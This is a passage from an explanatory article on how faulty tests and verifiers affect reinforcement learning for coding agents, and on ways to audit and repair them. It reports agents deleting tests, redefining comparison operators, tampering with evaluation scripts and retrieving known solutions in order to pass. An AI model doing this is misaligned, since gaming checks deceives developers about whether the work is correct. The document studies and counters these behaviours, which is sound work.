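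Another way to separate these explanations is to make the tests contradict the task. Sion and April describe *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark that does this. Suppose the task asks for customers in order of signup date, but a test expects the reverse. A program that follows the task has to fail, so any pass shows that the agent didn't follow the specification. Incompleteness can't explain such a pass. The agents' methods ranged from deleting tests to redefining basic operations such as comparison.

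Even then, passing the test doesn't prove bad intent. An agent might reasonably treat the test as a more precise description of what the user wants, unless the instructions say the written task takes priority. It could still mention the conflict in its final message. Oracle errors create the same conflict by accident when the agent can see the test.

### How often this happens during training

The Qwen team used an automated reviewer to look for suspicious behaviour in rollouts from its Qwen-Turbo model on training tasks. The table, based on figures in *The Verification Horizon*, shows how common each behaviour was and how often rollouts with that behaviour passed the task's tests.

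| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shaping the patch to suit the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation scripts | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the actual solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
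| Tampering with the test oracle | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Overfitting to visible tests was the most common behaviour. Rollouts with it passed 12 points less often than the rest, which passed about 63.6% of the time. The correlation is weak (−0.112 on a scale from −1 to 1), and it doesn't show that overfitting caused the failures. Agents may overfit to the visible tests when a task is hard and they haven't found a better approach.

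This behaviour can still do harm in training despite its lower pass rate. It occurred in 30% of rollouts and about half of those passed, so it accounts for roughly a quarter of all rewarded rollouts. Some of that code may be correct, because the reviewer judged how the agent worked rather than whether the patch solved the problem.

Attempts that retrieved the solution were much rarer but passed more often than average, so training can easily reinforce this behaviour. The Qwen team therefore penalised this and similar shortcuts during training. On three benchmarks, passes with a flagged shortcut fell from an average of 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%, and passes without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at that total would have thought the penalty had made the model worse. But the same monitor supplied both the penalties and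 these figures, so a passing attempt that used a shortcut it didn't detect was counted as a pass without a shortcut.

### Was the agent doing what it was told?

The objection that it is unfair to blame an agent for making tests pass when the user asked it to has some force for SpecBench and the study by Ahmed and colleagues. The refinement system in that study and two of SpecBench's three outer programs used test results to decide which code to keep, so they would have favoured code that fits the tests even if every prompt had warned against it.

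The objection is weaker for *Building to the Test*. In every condition, the task file specified "standalone, reusable building blocks" rather than a demo, and a page with the features written directly into it doesn't meet that specification. Even under the looser instructions, the agent was supposed to stop only when the tests passed and it had covered the rest of the task.

The wording of the prompt may still have mattered for Claude. It bypassed the library in none of its three runs when the prompt warned against treating the tests as the goal, and in two of three under the looser prompt. But chance could easily produce a difference that small, and the looser prompt also told the agent to fix any failures and rerun the tests. The warning made little difference for GPT-5.5. It used the tests in two of its three runs with the warning, and both times it bypassed the library for three of the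 four features. In the third run, it opened the test tool's help page but never ran the tests, and it delivered a real library that passed 161 of them.

In an earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues tried a more direct instruction, asking agents from time to time to review their own work for signs of reward hacking. The agents had to improve code as scored by a public measure, and a private measure checked whether the improvement held up more widely. On one set of tasks, which asked for faster code for graphics processors, the share of runs that improved only the public measure fell from 78.5% to about 60% under two of the four review schedules and didn't fall under the other two. On a second set, which asked for better solutions to problems such as scheduling and packing, the most harmful schedule raised that share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

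## Checking an oracle before training on it

Warning agents not to game the tests had mixed results, and no warning helps when the tests are wrong. Developers can look for faulty tests before training starts. The fastest check takes two program runs per task and the slowest takes an engineer's time, so a developer with hundreds of thousands of tasks can run only the fast checks on all of them.

### Running the reference solution and the unsolved task

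The tests should pass on the reference solution and fail on the unsolved task the agent receives. SWE-Universe applies this check to bug fixes with its fail-before, pass-after rule. If the reference solution fails, something is wrong with the expected outcomes, the checking script or the software environment. If the unsolved task passes, an agent can earn a reward for doing nothing. Yin and colleagues found such a fault in SWE-bench's scoring code, which gave full credit to a report with no test results, so a submission that changed nothing could pass.

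The reference solution is worth running more than once. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the same solution passed in some runs and failed in others.

A test that fails on the reference solution isn't always wrong. In Sion and April's study, 323 tests written by verifying agents failed on the reference program, but 282 of them failed only because the test runner called them without their arguments. A pipeline that deletes every test the reference solution fails would have deleted those 282 too. The runner's mistake came to light when a building agent, which had received the failures as bug reports, replied that the tests were at fault. Wrong expected outcomes made up only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifying agents' tests.

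This check misses any error that the reference solution and the tests share, such as sorting the customers' signup dates as text. It can also miss an invalid test when the reference solution is more permissive than the task requires. Some of the tests in Sion and April's study required a service to accept passwords with characters that can't be encoded. The specification doesn't cover such passwords, but the reference program happens to accept them, so the tests looked valid. These tests later blocked two correct programs.

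### Running other correct solutions

To find requirements the task never stated, a developer needs correct solutions that differ from the reference, like the alternative programs in SpecGuardBench. A database query that returns Dev before Chloe would expose the rule about tied customers. Correct alternatives can also reveal wrong expected outcomes. For example, a program that sorts in calendar order fails tests that expect text order.

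Five tasks from BFCL, a benchmark that checks which functions a model calls, had a fault of this kind. Each task's rules conflicted with its answer key over whether a call could leave out an argument that has a default value. Checking with a reference solution that spells out every argument would never reveal the conflict, so the check also needs an equally good call that omits one.

Contest problems come with many human solutions, but for most other tasks someone has to create alternative solutions. For VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues built 840 that change only irrelevant details and 504 that solve the task in a different way. They recommend tracing every condition in a verifier to the instructions, the tool definitions or the rules of the environment, then testing it with a solution that varies something those sources don't specify.

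Establishing that an alternative is correct takes the most work. If an alternative fails a test, either the test is too strict or the alternative is wrong, and somebody has to decide which. Using the official tests to label the alternatives makes the check circular. The patches in SWEPatchTest, for example, were labeled using the official tests, so they are useful for evaluating generated suites but cannot show that an official test is too strict.

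Correct alternatives can't reveal missing checks. A verifier that passes everything would accept them all.

### Breaking the solution on purpose

Mutation testing instead checks whether the tests reject faulty code. A program makes small changes to a correct solution, like those Charoosaei and colleagues used to plant faults, and runs the tests on each altered version, or mutant. The mutation score is the share of faulty mutants that the tests reject. For the customer task, one mutant might drop every record without a signup date, and if that mutant passes, the tests are missing a check.

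Tests can have a high mutation score and still miss faults. In Sion and April's study, the building agents' own tests had a median mutation score of 95.2% but caught only 85.1% of the 46 faults the researchers planted. One fault that these tests never caught tied a payment's identifying key to the login session instead of the user, so a retry after a new login could create a second payment. The automatic edits to single operators or values used in mutation testing rarely produce a fault like that.

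Overly strict tests also score well in mutation testing. If the specification allows Chloe and Dev in either order, a mutant that puts Dev first is still correct, but a test that requires input order rejects it, and an automatic count records the rejection as a caught fault. Mutation testing is therefore much more informative when the tests are also run on a set of correct alternative implementations.

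When a task's result is data rather than code, a developer can test the verifier by altering the reference outputs directly. Rajan did this for the scientific computing tasks described earlier and found that five of 40 verifiers were too loose. The check used 780 altered outputs, about 20 per task, and needed no language model.

Attacks by a model had missed the faults in all five of these verifiers. Single attempts by Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed against all five, and an agent with up to an hour per task failed against the four it finished. Rajan's explanation is that an attacker looks for a shortcut, whereas altered outputs reveal loose tolerances and values that the verifier never reads. An inaccurate solution could benefit from either fault without anyone trying to exploit it.

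Mutation testing only covers the kinds of error that somebody thought to introduce. It also assumes the reference solution is correct, so it can't reveal errors in that solution.

### How the VerifierBench audit combined these checks

Yin and colleagues audited the official verifiers of 267 tasks from existing benchmarks before using them in VerifierBench. They wrote a set of correct and incorrect sample solutions for each task and labelled them from the task's requirements. They then applied six checks:

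1. **Replay.** Run the official verifier on every sample and compare its verdict with the label.
2. **Repeatability.** Run it again from the same starting state and confirm that the verdict doesn't change.
3. **Provenance.** Link every recorded verdict to the exact versions of the sample and the verifier that produced it.
4. **Consistent labels.** Look for samples that give the verifier identical information but have opposite labels.
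5. **Trivial verifiers.** Confirm that the samples would expose a verifier that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution.
6. **Mutation.** Remove or weaken one check in the official verifier and confirm that at least one sample gets a different verdict. Yin and colleagues did this 1,410 times across the tasks they kept.

Unlike ordinary mutation testing, the mutation step changes the verifier instead of the solution. If deleting a check changes no verdict, none of the samples shows whether that check works. This step and the one with trivial verifiers therefore assess the samples, which matters because a small or one-sided collection would make a poor verifier look good.

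The audit excluded 45 of the 267 tasks.

| Source | Tasks excluded | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 35 | Skipped tests counted as passes |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | A browser that failed to start counted as a successful check |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | Different verdicts on the same solution |
| BFCL | 5 | Answer key conflicted with the rules on default arguments |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | Misread test results and full credit for empty reports |

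A skipped test is one that the testing software does not run, for instance because a required library is missing. A normal check with the reference solution could miss the fault in the 35 Terminal-Bench tasks, because nothing causes the tests to be skipped when the solution and the environment both work.

All 35 tasks used the same faulty script for reading test results. Among the other 232 tasks, the audit excluded 10, or 4.3%. The overall exclusion rate of 17% is therefore a poor guide to how often benchmark authors make separate mistakes, but it shows how many tasks one mistake in shared code can affect. Such a mistake is also easy to repair, since one correction fixes every task that uses the script.

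When the label and the verdict disagreed, Yin and colleagues went back to the task's requirements. They point out that agreement doesn't prove either one right, because the person or program that labelled a sample may have misread the task in the same way as the verifier.

### Comparing two oracles

A second oracle, made separately from the first, can reveal errors that the first shares with its reference solution. It reveals fewer of them when the two oracles make the same mistakes.

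Suppose two oracles each give a pass-or-fail verdict on 1,000 cases and each is wrong on 100. If their errors are independent, the second oracle is right on 90 of the 100 cases that the first gets wrong, so comparing their verdicts exposes those 90 errors.

Now suppose that half of each oracle's errors come from one shared misreading of the task. Both oracles are wrong on those 50 cases, so comparing them doesn't reveal these errors. The first oracle's other 50 errors fall among the remaining 950 cases, where the second is wrong 50 times, or 5.3% of the time. The comparison therefore exposes about 47 of those 50, or 47% of all the first oracle's errors.

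| Per 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| First oracle's errors | 100 | 100 |
| Errors exposed | 90 | 47 |
| Errors that remain | 10 | 53 |
| Cases on which the oracles disagree | 180 | 95 |
| Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.8% |

If two oracles each give the wrong verdict 10% of the time, keeping only the verdicts they agree on cuts the error rate to 1.2% when their errors are independent, but only to 5.8% when half the errors come from a shared misreading. The shared misreading also roughly halves the number of disagreements, so the pair with more undetected errors looks more reliable.

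The table assumes that two wrong verdicts always match, which is true for pass or fail. For outputs such as numbers or lists, two unrelated mistakes will usually give different results, so the comparison exposes nearly all independent errors. It still misses shared misreadings, because they produce the same wrong output.

The classic evidence on shared errors comes from human programmers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program from one specification without discussing it. The program uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After each program passed 200 random tests, they ran it on a million more, using a heavily tested 28th program as the oracle.

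Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Given their individual failure rates, if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. In fact, this happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined occurred at both universities. In one case, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Three such points form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these possibilities. Knight and Leveson blamed the difficulty of the geometry, not the specification. They also questioned treating an output as correct whenever two programs agree, as the agreement filters in some training pipelines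 do.

Some supporters of multi-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found a similar result with coding agents. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, they gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

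Their most common mistake was also geometric. The task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller, especially if the points are nearly in line. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and with several agent tools. Among pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool, so changing the tool made identical failures only a little less common.

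Ron and colleagues also tried majority voting among three programs, which reduced average failures per million tests from 387 to 131. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the approach is useful with coding agents. But one very faulty program accounts for more than half of the 387, and two decent programs can outvote it even if they share some mistakes. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests.

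Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered far more tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, testing 12 models on 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. Groups of three or five programs achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement expected if programs failed independently, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. Even programs that failed on different tests often contained the same underlying mistake.

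Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They did so more often when both were accurate, came from the same developer, or had a similar size or architecture.

These studies looked at programs and answers, not tests. They apply fairly directly to model-written reference programs, but less directly to agents that write a whole verifier, where the choice of inputs also matters. Sion and April's finding that a verifier from a different provider didn't help comes from only one pair of models. That verifier did worse than the same-model one on 13 of the 46 planted faults and better on none, which may just mean the second model was worse at testing.

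Sometimes two oracles disagree and neither is wrong. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the specification was unclear about how to measure certain angles, so some programs differed from the reference in borderline cases. A developer would want to know about this ambiguity before training on the task. If two reference programs order tied customers differently, that also shows that the task doesn't specify the order. But comparing the programs won't reveal a fault on an input that nobody tries, such as a missing date.

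### Checking properties instead of answers

A developer without a second oracle can still check whether the first one's expected outputs have properties that any correct output must have. For the customer task, every expected output should contain the same records as the input, and the dates should never go backwards. Checking the date order exposes the text-order error, as long as the checking program reads the dates correctly. Checking the records doesn't expose it, because sorting as text keeps every record.

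Some properties, called metamorphic relations, relate one run of a program to another. They are useful when nobody knows the right answer. For example, moving every signup date forward by one month shouldn't change the order of the customers. With Ana on 9/2/2025 and Ben on 10/1/2025, the faulty reference program returns Ben, then Ana. With both dates moved forward a month, to 10/2/2025 and 11/1/2025, it returns Ana, then Ben. The change in order proves that the program is wrong, without showing which order is right. Moving the dates forward by a year wouldn't reveal the fault, because the dates would still sort the same way as text.

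Another relation can reveal incidental behaviour. If the developer swaps Chloe and Dev in the reference program's input and their order in the output also changes, the program orders tied customers by their position in the input.

Sion and April asked their verifying agents for rules of this kind, especially for services where the order of requests matters. A typical rule is that repeating a payment request must not create a second transaction. They measured the rules together with ordinary examples, so the results don't show how much the rules contributed.

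Checking properties on thousands of inputs takes little compute, but someone has to think of the properties, and a model that proposes them can misread the task here too. For example, requiring the output to have as many records as the input is sensible for sorting, but wrong if the task also asks for duplicates to be removed. Even correct properties usually allow some wrong answers, just as checking that a cosine function returns values between -1 and 1 does not catch wrong values within that range.

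### Asking a model to read the task and its tests

Whether a bug report mentions a function name that the tests require is a question about text, and no program run can answer it. For this, a developer can use a language model. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent built by the Qwen team that inspects each task before training. It gets the task description, the project, the tests and sometimes the developers' fix. It can read files and run commands, and it answers two questions:

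- Is the description clear and complete enough for an agent to solve the task?
- Do the tests check what the description asks for?

The team compared the agent's answers with human labels. Precision is the share of agent-approved tasks that people also approved, and recall is the share of human-approved tasks that the agent also approved. Each row uses the Qwen-Max model and a majority of three votes.

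| What the agent was given | Clear description: precision | Clear description: recall | Matching tests: precision | Matching tests: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task, project and tests | 95.5% | 92.2% | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| Also worked examples | 100% | 85.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| Also the developers' fix | 100% | 83.1% | 75.9% | 87.2% |

The agent was good at recognising clear descriptions but much less reliable at judging the tests. In the last row, about a quarter of the tasks it approved had tests that didn't match the description, and it rejected about one in eight of the tasks whose tests did match.

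When the agent was shown the fix, it approved more tasks, both correctly and incorrectly. This may be the same weakness that SpecGuardBench found, where models treat details of the code they have seen as requirements. But the differences are small. The percentages fit a sample with only 47 matching tasks, in which case seeing the fix led the agent to correctly approve four more of them and wrongly approve three more of the other tasks.

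The Qwen team then applied the filter to the SWE-Universe tasks, and the share of good tasks rose. The finding that poor-quality tasks were more common among those its model never solved comes from a separate collection, SWE-ReBench. That finding needs some caution if the inspecting agent assigned the quality labels, since it might mistake a task it can't follow for a badly described one.

A Qwen-Turbo model trained on the filtered tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro than one trained without the filter, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. This is direct evidence that removing bad tasks before training can help, and none of the checks above has such evidence. The comparison doesn't show which removals mattered, because the filter discards tasks with unclear descriptions as well as tasks with mismatched tests. SWE-bench Pro itself has many faulty tasks, so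 part of the gain on it may be on questionable tests.

Running the code, when possible, is more reliable than asking a model what it will do. Rajan asked a model whether newly written tests would catch particular wrong patches, then ran the tests. Of the 61 "yes" answers that the runs could settle, 31 were right. In 14 cases the test failed on the reference solution, and in 16 it passed the wrong patch as well. Finding all 30 mistakes took two program runs per test.

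### Having people review a sample

People can notice faults that no program was written to detect, but manual review is slow. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on its second version and repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. That is about 33 minutes for each of the 731. At that rate, reviewing SWE-Universe's 807,693 tasks would take around 446,000 hours, or more than 200 working years.

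Faults also remain after careful review. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks that developers screened for SWE-bench Verified, but Zhang and colleagues note that 26 of the final 500 were later found to have tests that accept wrong patches. After the repair of SWE-bench Pro, Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of the remaining tasks, once without seeing the tests and once with them. On 23 tasks, a wrong patch passed. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests. A missing test is probably harder for a reviewer to notice than one that doesn't match the task description.

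People can review a random sample of a large training set to estimate how many tasks are faulty. Suppose they check 100 tasks and find nothing wrong. If 3% of all the tasks were faulty, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so the developer can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3%. In a set the size of SWE-Universe, that could still mean 24,000 faulty tasks, and the reviewers wouldn't know which ones they were.

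Reviewers can get more done by looking at cases where automatic checks conflict. When Zhang and colleagues checked the official verifiers they used to evaluate Veritas, people examined every sample solution whose verdict contradicted its intended label. The result still depends on the automatic checks, because people never see a case where the label and the verifier are wrong in the same way.

The table shows what each check can find. It omits held-out tests because they measure an agent's code and can contain the same faults as the tests used for training.

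| Check | Wrong expected outcomes | Requirements nobody stated | Requirements left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution passes, unsolved task fails | Only if the reference solution is right on that point | Rarely, because the reference solution usually meets them | Only if doing nothing passes |
| Other correct solutions pass | Yes, unless they share the error | Yes, if one of them does the thing differently | No |
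| Broken solutions or outputs fail | No | No, and overly strict tests score well | Yes, for the kinds of fault tried |
| A second oracle agrees | Yes, unless both misread the task | Yes, where the two make different choices | Only on inputs that someone tries |
| Properties and relations hold | Yes, if the error breaks one | Sometimes, as with the order of ties | Only if the property becomes a test |
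| A model reads the task and tests | Sometimes | Often, with many mistakes | Sometimes |
| People review a sample | Yes, in the tasks they review | Yes, in the tasks they review | Less reliably |

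## Repairing tests and replacing fixed expected outputs

A developer who finds a faulty test can drop the task, rewrite its description or change the test. Dropping tasks is simple but wasteful. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu and colleagues rejected more than half of their 17,861 runnable training tasks because the tests didn't match the bug report. The largest group of rejected tasks, 5,351 in all, had tests so loose that a plausible but wrong patch earned the full reward.

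Adding a sentence to the task description can make an overly strict test fair, but fixing a loose test requires a new check. If a model writes that check, it is another generated oracle and can go wrong in the same ways as the first.

### Two conditions for a new test

A new test has to pass on the reference solution and fail on the wrong code that prompted it. Suppose an agent earned a reward for a program that wrongly drops customers without a signup date. The new test could include such a customer and check that every record appears in the output. The agent's program would then fail, while a reference program that keeps all the records would pass.

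Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, write tests of this kind for SWE-bench Verified tasks where wrong patches had been accepted. In one run, the model wrote 111 tests. Of the 105 that gave a clear pass or fail on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) failed. Rajan looked closely at six faulty tests and found an ordinary mistake in each, such as a wrong import path, a repeated argument or an assertion that reversed the documented behaviour.

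When a model judged that a test would catch its target, it was right in only 31 of the 61 cases that could be settled by running the tests. It was right in 5 of the 19 cases where nobody had first run the tests on the reference, and in 26 of the 42 where Rajan had already discarded the tests that failed on it.

A task counts as repaired only if its tests catch every known wrong patch, so these errors add up. In the run without the reference check, the judge reported that seven of eight tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. With the check, the judge reported five and running the tests confirmed two. However, a file mix-up gave the test writer the wrong targets in the second run, so the result is weak evidence about the check's effect. The pipeline raised no error, and Rajan found the problem only by running the tests on the original patches.

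Rajan's newer pipeline counts a wrong patch as fixed only if a test meets both conditions when it runs. It produced such tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in SWE-smith's training data and for all nine in the Open-SWE-Traces sample. These results are not directly comparable with the 61.9% failure rate, because they count patches for which at least one test worked, however many others failed.

A test can meet both conditions and still reject correct programs. If the reference program puts customers without a date last, a test that requires this order passes on the reference and fails on the program that drops those customers, but it also fails on every correct program that puts them first. The conditions also depend on the reference being correct. In some of the SWE-smith cases, the rewarded patch follows the bug report more closely than the reference does, so a test that favours the reference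 enforces the reference's error.

New tests can reject patches other than the ones they were written for. In one experiment, Rajan wrote tests for 12 wrong patches from the DeepSWE leaderboard, then ran them on all 437 patches that had passed the same eight tasks. The tests rejected the original 12 and 19 others. Nobody has reviewed those 19, so it is unclear whether the tests catch a general type of mistake or falsely reject correct patches.

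### Repair by engineers

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe a repair that relied much more on people. They repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and discarded 89. In the last of three rounds, they looked for faults in two ways:

- An agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch, without running anything. This led to flags on 161 tasks.
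- Four combinations of model and agent tool attempted every task, and a model read each failure to see whether the tests had rejected a reasonable solution. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first method had missed.

Twenty-three engineers then checked the flags on these 200 tasks and rejected the flags on 45. If a gap was in the instructions, one engineer edited the text, and a second, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, tried to solve the task from the new text alone. They kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

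In one task, the program has to list the applications on a Mac. The test expected the name "Sample", but the original instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems in a follow-up test solved the task, which none had solved before.

Dan and colleagues attribute the 404 engineer-hours to checking these flags. That is about two hours per flagged task, compared with 33 minutes per task when averaged over the whole benchmark. A final review then led to edits in another 340 tasks, mostly to the scripts that run the tests and read their results.

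| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grading script or software environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The engineers repaired most of the tasks with unstated requirements but almost none of those with weak tests, because a rule required them to leave the hidden tests unchanged and discard any task whose hidden tests were at fault. Dan and colleagues wanted to avoid changing what the benchmark measures. This matters less for training data, where a developer can change a test freely as long as the new one is correct.

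Weak tests that nobody flagged also stayed in the benchmark. This probably helps explain why, after the repair, Rajan could still get wrong patches past the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. He has since produced tests that meet both conditions for all 23.

### Training on repaired tests

Liu and colleagues tested whether stronger tests lead to a better model. For each of the 5,351 tasks with loose tests, they tried to add checks that rejected the plausible wrong patches. The reference fix still had to pass, and every new check had to follow from the bug report or from established public behaviour, not from the fix's implementation. They succeeded for 4,909 tasks (91.7%).

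They then trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the original tests and once with the strengthened tests, keeping everything else the same. On held-out problems from SWE-bench Verified, the model trained on the strengthened tests scored higher at every checkpoint where they compared the two. It reached 59.1% after 200 training steps, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps.

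By step 250 of training, however, the model with the original tests had mastered 40.9% of its tasks, meaning that all eight rollouts passed, compared with 29.0% for the model with the strengthened tests. A developer who watched only the training results would have chosen the worse tests. Liu and colleagues treat the difference as an estimate of how much of the apparent mastery was false. Some of the difference could also come from new checks that reject correct code, but such checks wouldn't explain why the model with the strengthened tests scored better on held-out problems.

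This seems to conflict with Zhang's experiment on short Python exercises, where a model trained on leaky tests finished only 0.20 points behind. The tasks may account for the difference. Liu and colleagues deliberately used tasks whose tests had already accepted a wrong patch, and there are many more ways to write an incomplete fix for a bug in a real project than for a short function. Zhang's evidence is statistically stronger. Most comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* rest on a single run of each version, and a lead at several checkpoints of one run is weaker evidence than a lead in several runs.

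### Training a model to write tests

Repairing tests one at a time doesn't make the next generated test any better. A developer can instead train the test writer by reinforcement learning, provided that something trustworthy scores its tests. The basic reward works in steps:

1. Run the new test on a trusted solution. If the solution fails, the test earns nothing.
2. Run it on a solution known to be wrong. If that solution fails, the test earns the full reward.
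3. If both solutions pass, the test earns little or nothing.

The first step prevents the model from earning full marks with tests that reject everything, and the second prevents it from doing so with tests that accept everything.

In *HarnessLLM*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025) used a version of this reward for programming problems. Their model writes a small program that generates inputs and another that checks the results, instead of writing expected outputs. The checker can test properties, such as whether a list is sorted, so the model can try long inputs without working out the answer to each one.

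A test gets a reward of 1 if the trusted program passes and the faulty program fails. It gets 0.1 if its inputs are valid and make the two programs behave differently, but its checker wrongly rejects the trusted program or accepts the faulty one. Any other test gets 0. The 0.1 reward encourages the model to find inputs that distinguish the two programs before it can write good checkers.

This small reward can have a large effect under GRPO, which divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If one of eight tests earns 0.1 and the rest earn 0, the first test's advantage is 2.65, the same as if it had earned 1. Early training can therefore strongly reinforce a test with a bad checker. Once another test in the group earns 1, the 0.1 falls below the average.

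A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned from a larger model's successful tests. After this stage, 42% to 63% of its attempts, depending on the benchmark, produced tests that exposed the bug and that the trusted program passed. Reinforcement learning raised this to 70% to 74%. The same training with stored inputs and outputs instead of checkers reached 65% to 73%, so the checkers added only one to five percentage points. Even after training, 10% to 19% of attempts produced tests that the trusted program failed.

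Trusted programs are expensive to collect. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a system that trains one model to write both solutions and tests without using trusted programs. CURE still needs trusted tests for each problem. The model's reward for writing a solution is the number of these tests the solution passes, and a solution that passes all of them counts as correct.

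A generated test that accepts every correct solution among these gets a reward of one point for each wrong solution it rejects. If it rejects even one correct solution, it loses a point for each wrong solution it accepts. With four correct solutions and six wrong ones, a test that accepts all four correct ones and rejects five wrong ones scores 5. A test that rejects a correct solution and accepts five wrong ones scores −5. Tests that accept everything or reject everything score 0.

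If the trusted tests are incomplete, training under this scheme would discourage generated tests that fill the gaps. For example, if no trusted test includes a missing date, a program that crashes on one counts as correct. A generated test that catches the crash then appears to reject correct code, so it can't receive a positive reward.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, trained test writers for bugs in real projects. One agent writes tests, a program screens and locks them, and a second agent revises the code but cannot change the tests. The test writer learns to tell correct patches from incorrect ones. Training raised the test writer's success rate from 22.2% to 62.2% on a measure that appears to require a test to fail on the original code and pass on the developers' fix.

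### When the test writer and the coder share a mistake

Without an outside check on correctness, the test-writing model and the coding model can reward each other for the same error, because each is judged by whether the code passes the tests.

Wang and colleagues derive a condition for when generated tests help to choose the better of two programs. Their model assumes that correct code passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. Let p be the share of generated tests that are correct, u the chance that wrong code passes a correct test, and v the chance that wrong code passes a wrong test. The quantity that matters is

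μ = p × (1 − u) − (1 − p) × v.

This is the pass rate of correct code minus the pass rate of wrong code, so it equals J for a single generated test. As the number of tests grows, the correct program becomes more likely to pass more of them than the wrong program if μ is above 0, and less likely if μ is below 0. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

| | Separate mistakes | Shared misreading |
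|---|---|---|
| Generated tests that are correct (p) | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong code passes a correct test (u) | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong code passes a wrong test (v) | 10% | 90% |
| Average passes out of 16, correct code | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Average passes out of 16, wrong code | 5.4 | 10.6 |
| μ | 0.26 | −0.06 |

The tests are equally accurate in both columns. The shared misreading alone turns a useful set of tests into a harmful one.

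*ExecCritic* shows that bad generated tests can make a coding agent perform worse. The untrained coding agent solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified without generated tests, 57.3% when it revised its code using tests from an untrained test agent, and 65.3% when the tests came from the stronger GPT-5.6-sol. The coding agent and the untrained test agent used the same Qwen model but worked separately, so separation alone didn't prevent the drop. With both agents trained, the system solved 72.6%. Better tests alone don't explain that gain, because the coding agent had also trained to fix bugs directly.

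CURE's trained test writer can also supply the reward for training another model without trusted tests. Wang and colleagues report gains competitive with those from trusted tests. The only information about correctness then comes from what the test writer learned earlier, so nothing in the training loop can reveal mistakes that both models make.

### Proofs instead of tests

Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody chose, a proof can cover every possible input. A program verifier takes a program and a formal specification, which states precisely what the program must guarantee, and tries to prove that the program always meets it. It breaks the job into proof obligations, such as showing that the result is correct or that the program never reads past the end of a list.

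*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) used such a verifier as the reward. The model receives the specification and must write both the program and the hints the verifier needs to complete the proof. With a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns little at first because nearly every attempt fails. Ma and colleagues therefore give partial credit for the obligations a program meets.

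For writing code, obligations about the result have a weight of 1, and those about safety have a weight of 0.5. Suppose a program meets one of two obligations about the result and all four about safety. Its partial score is

(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

A complete proof adds 2 points, so it scores well above any partial proof. An audit checks that the model hasn't changed the specification or assumed what it was supposed to prove. Programs that fail the audit score below honest partial attempts.

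On held-out problems from DafnyBench, a collection of small verified programs, the share of attempts with a complete proof rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical settings, it reached 71.0%. The 93.5% result included help during the task from a second model trained only on completing proofs. Without that help, the share was 88.7%.

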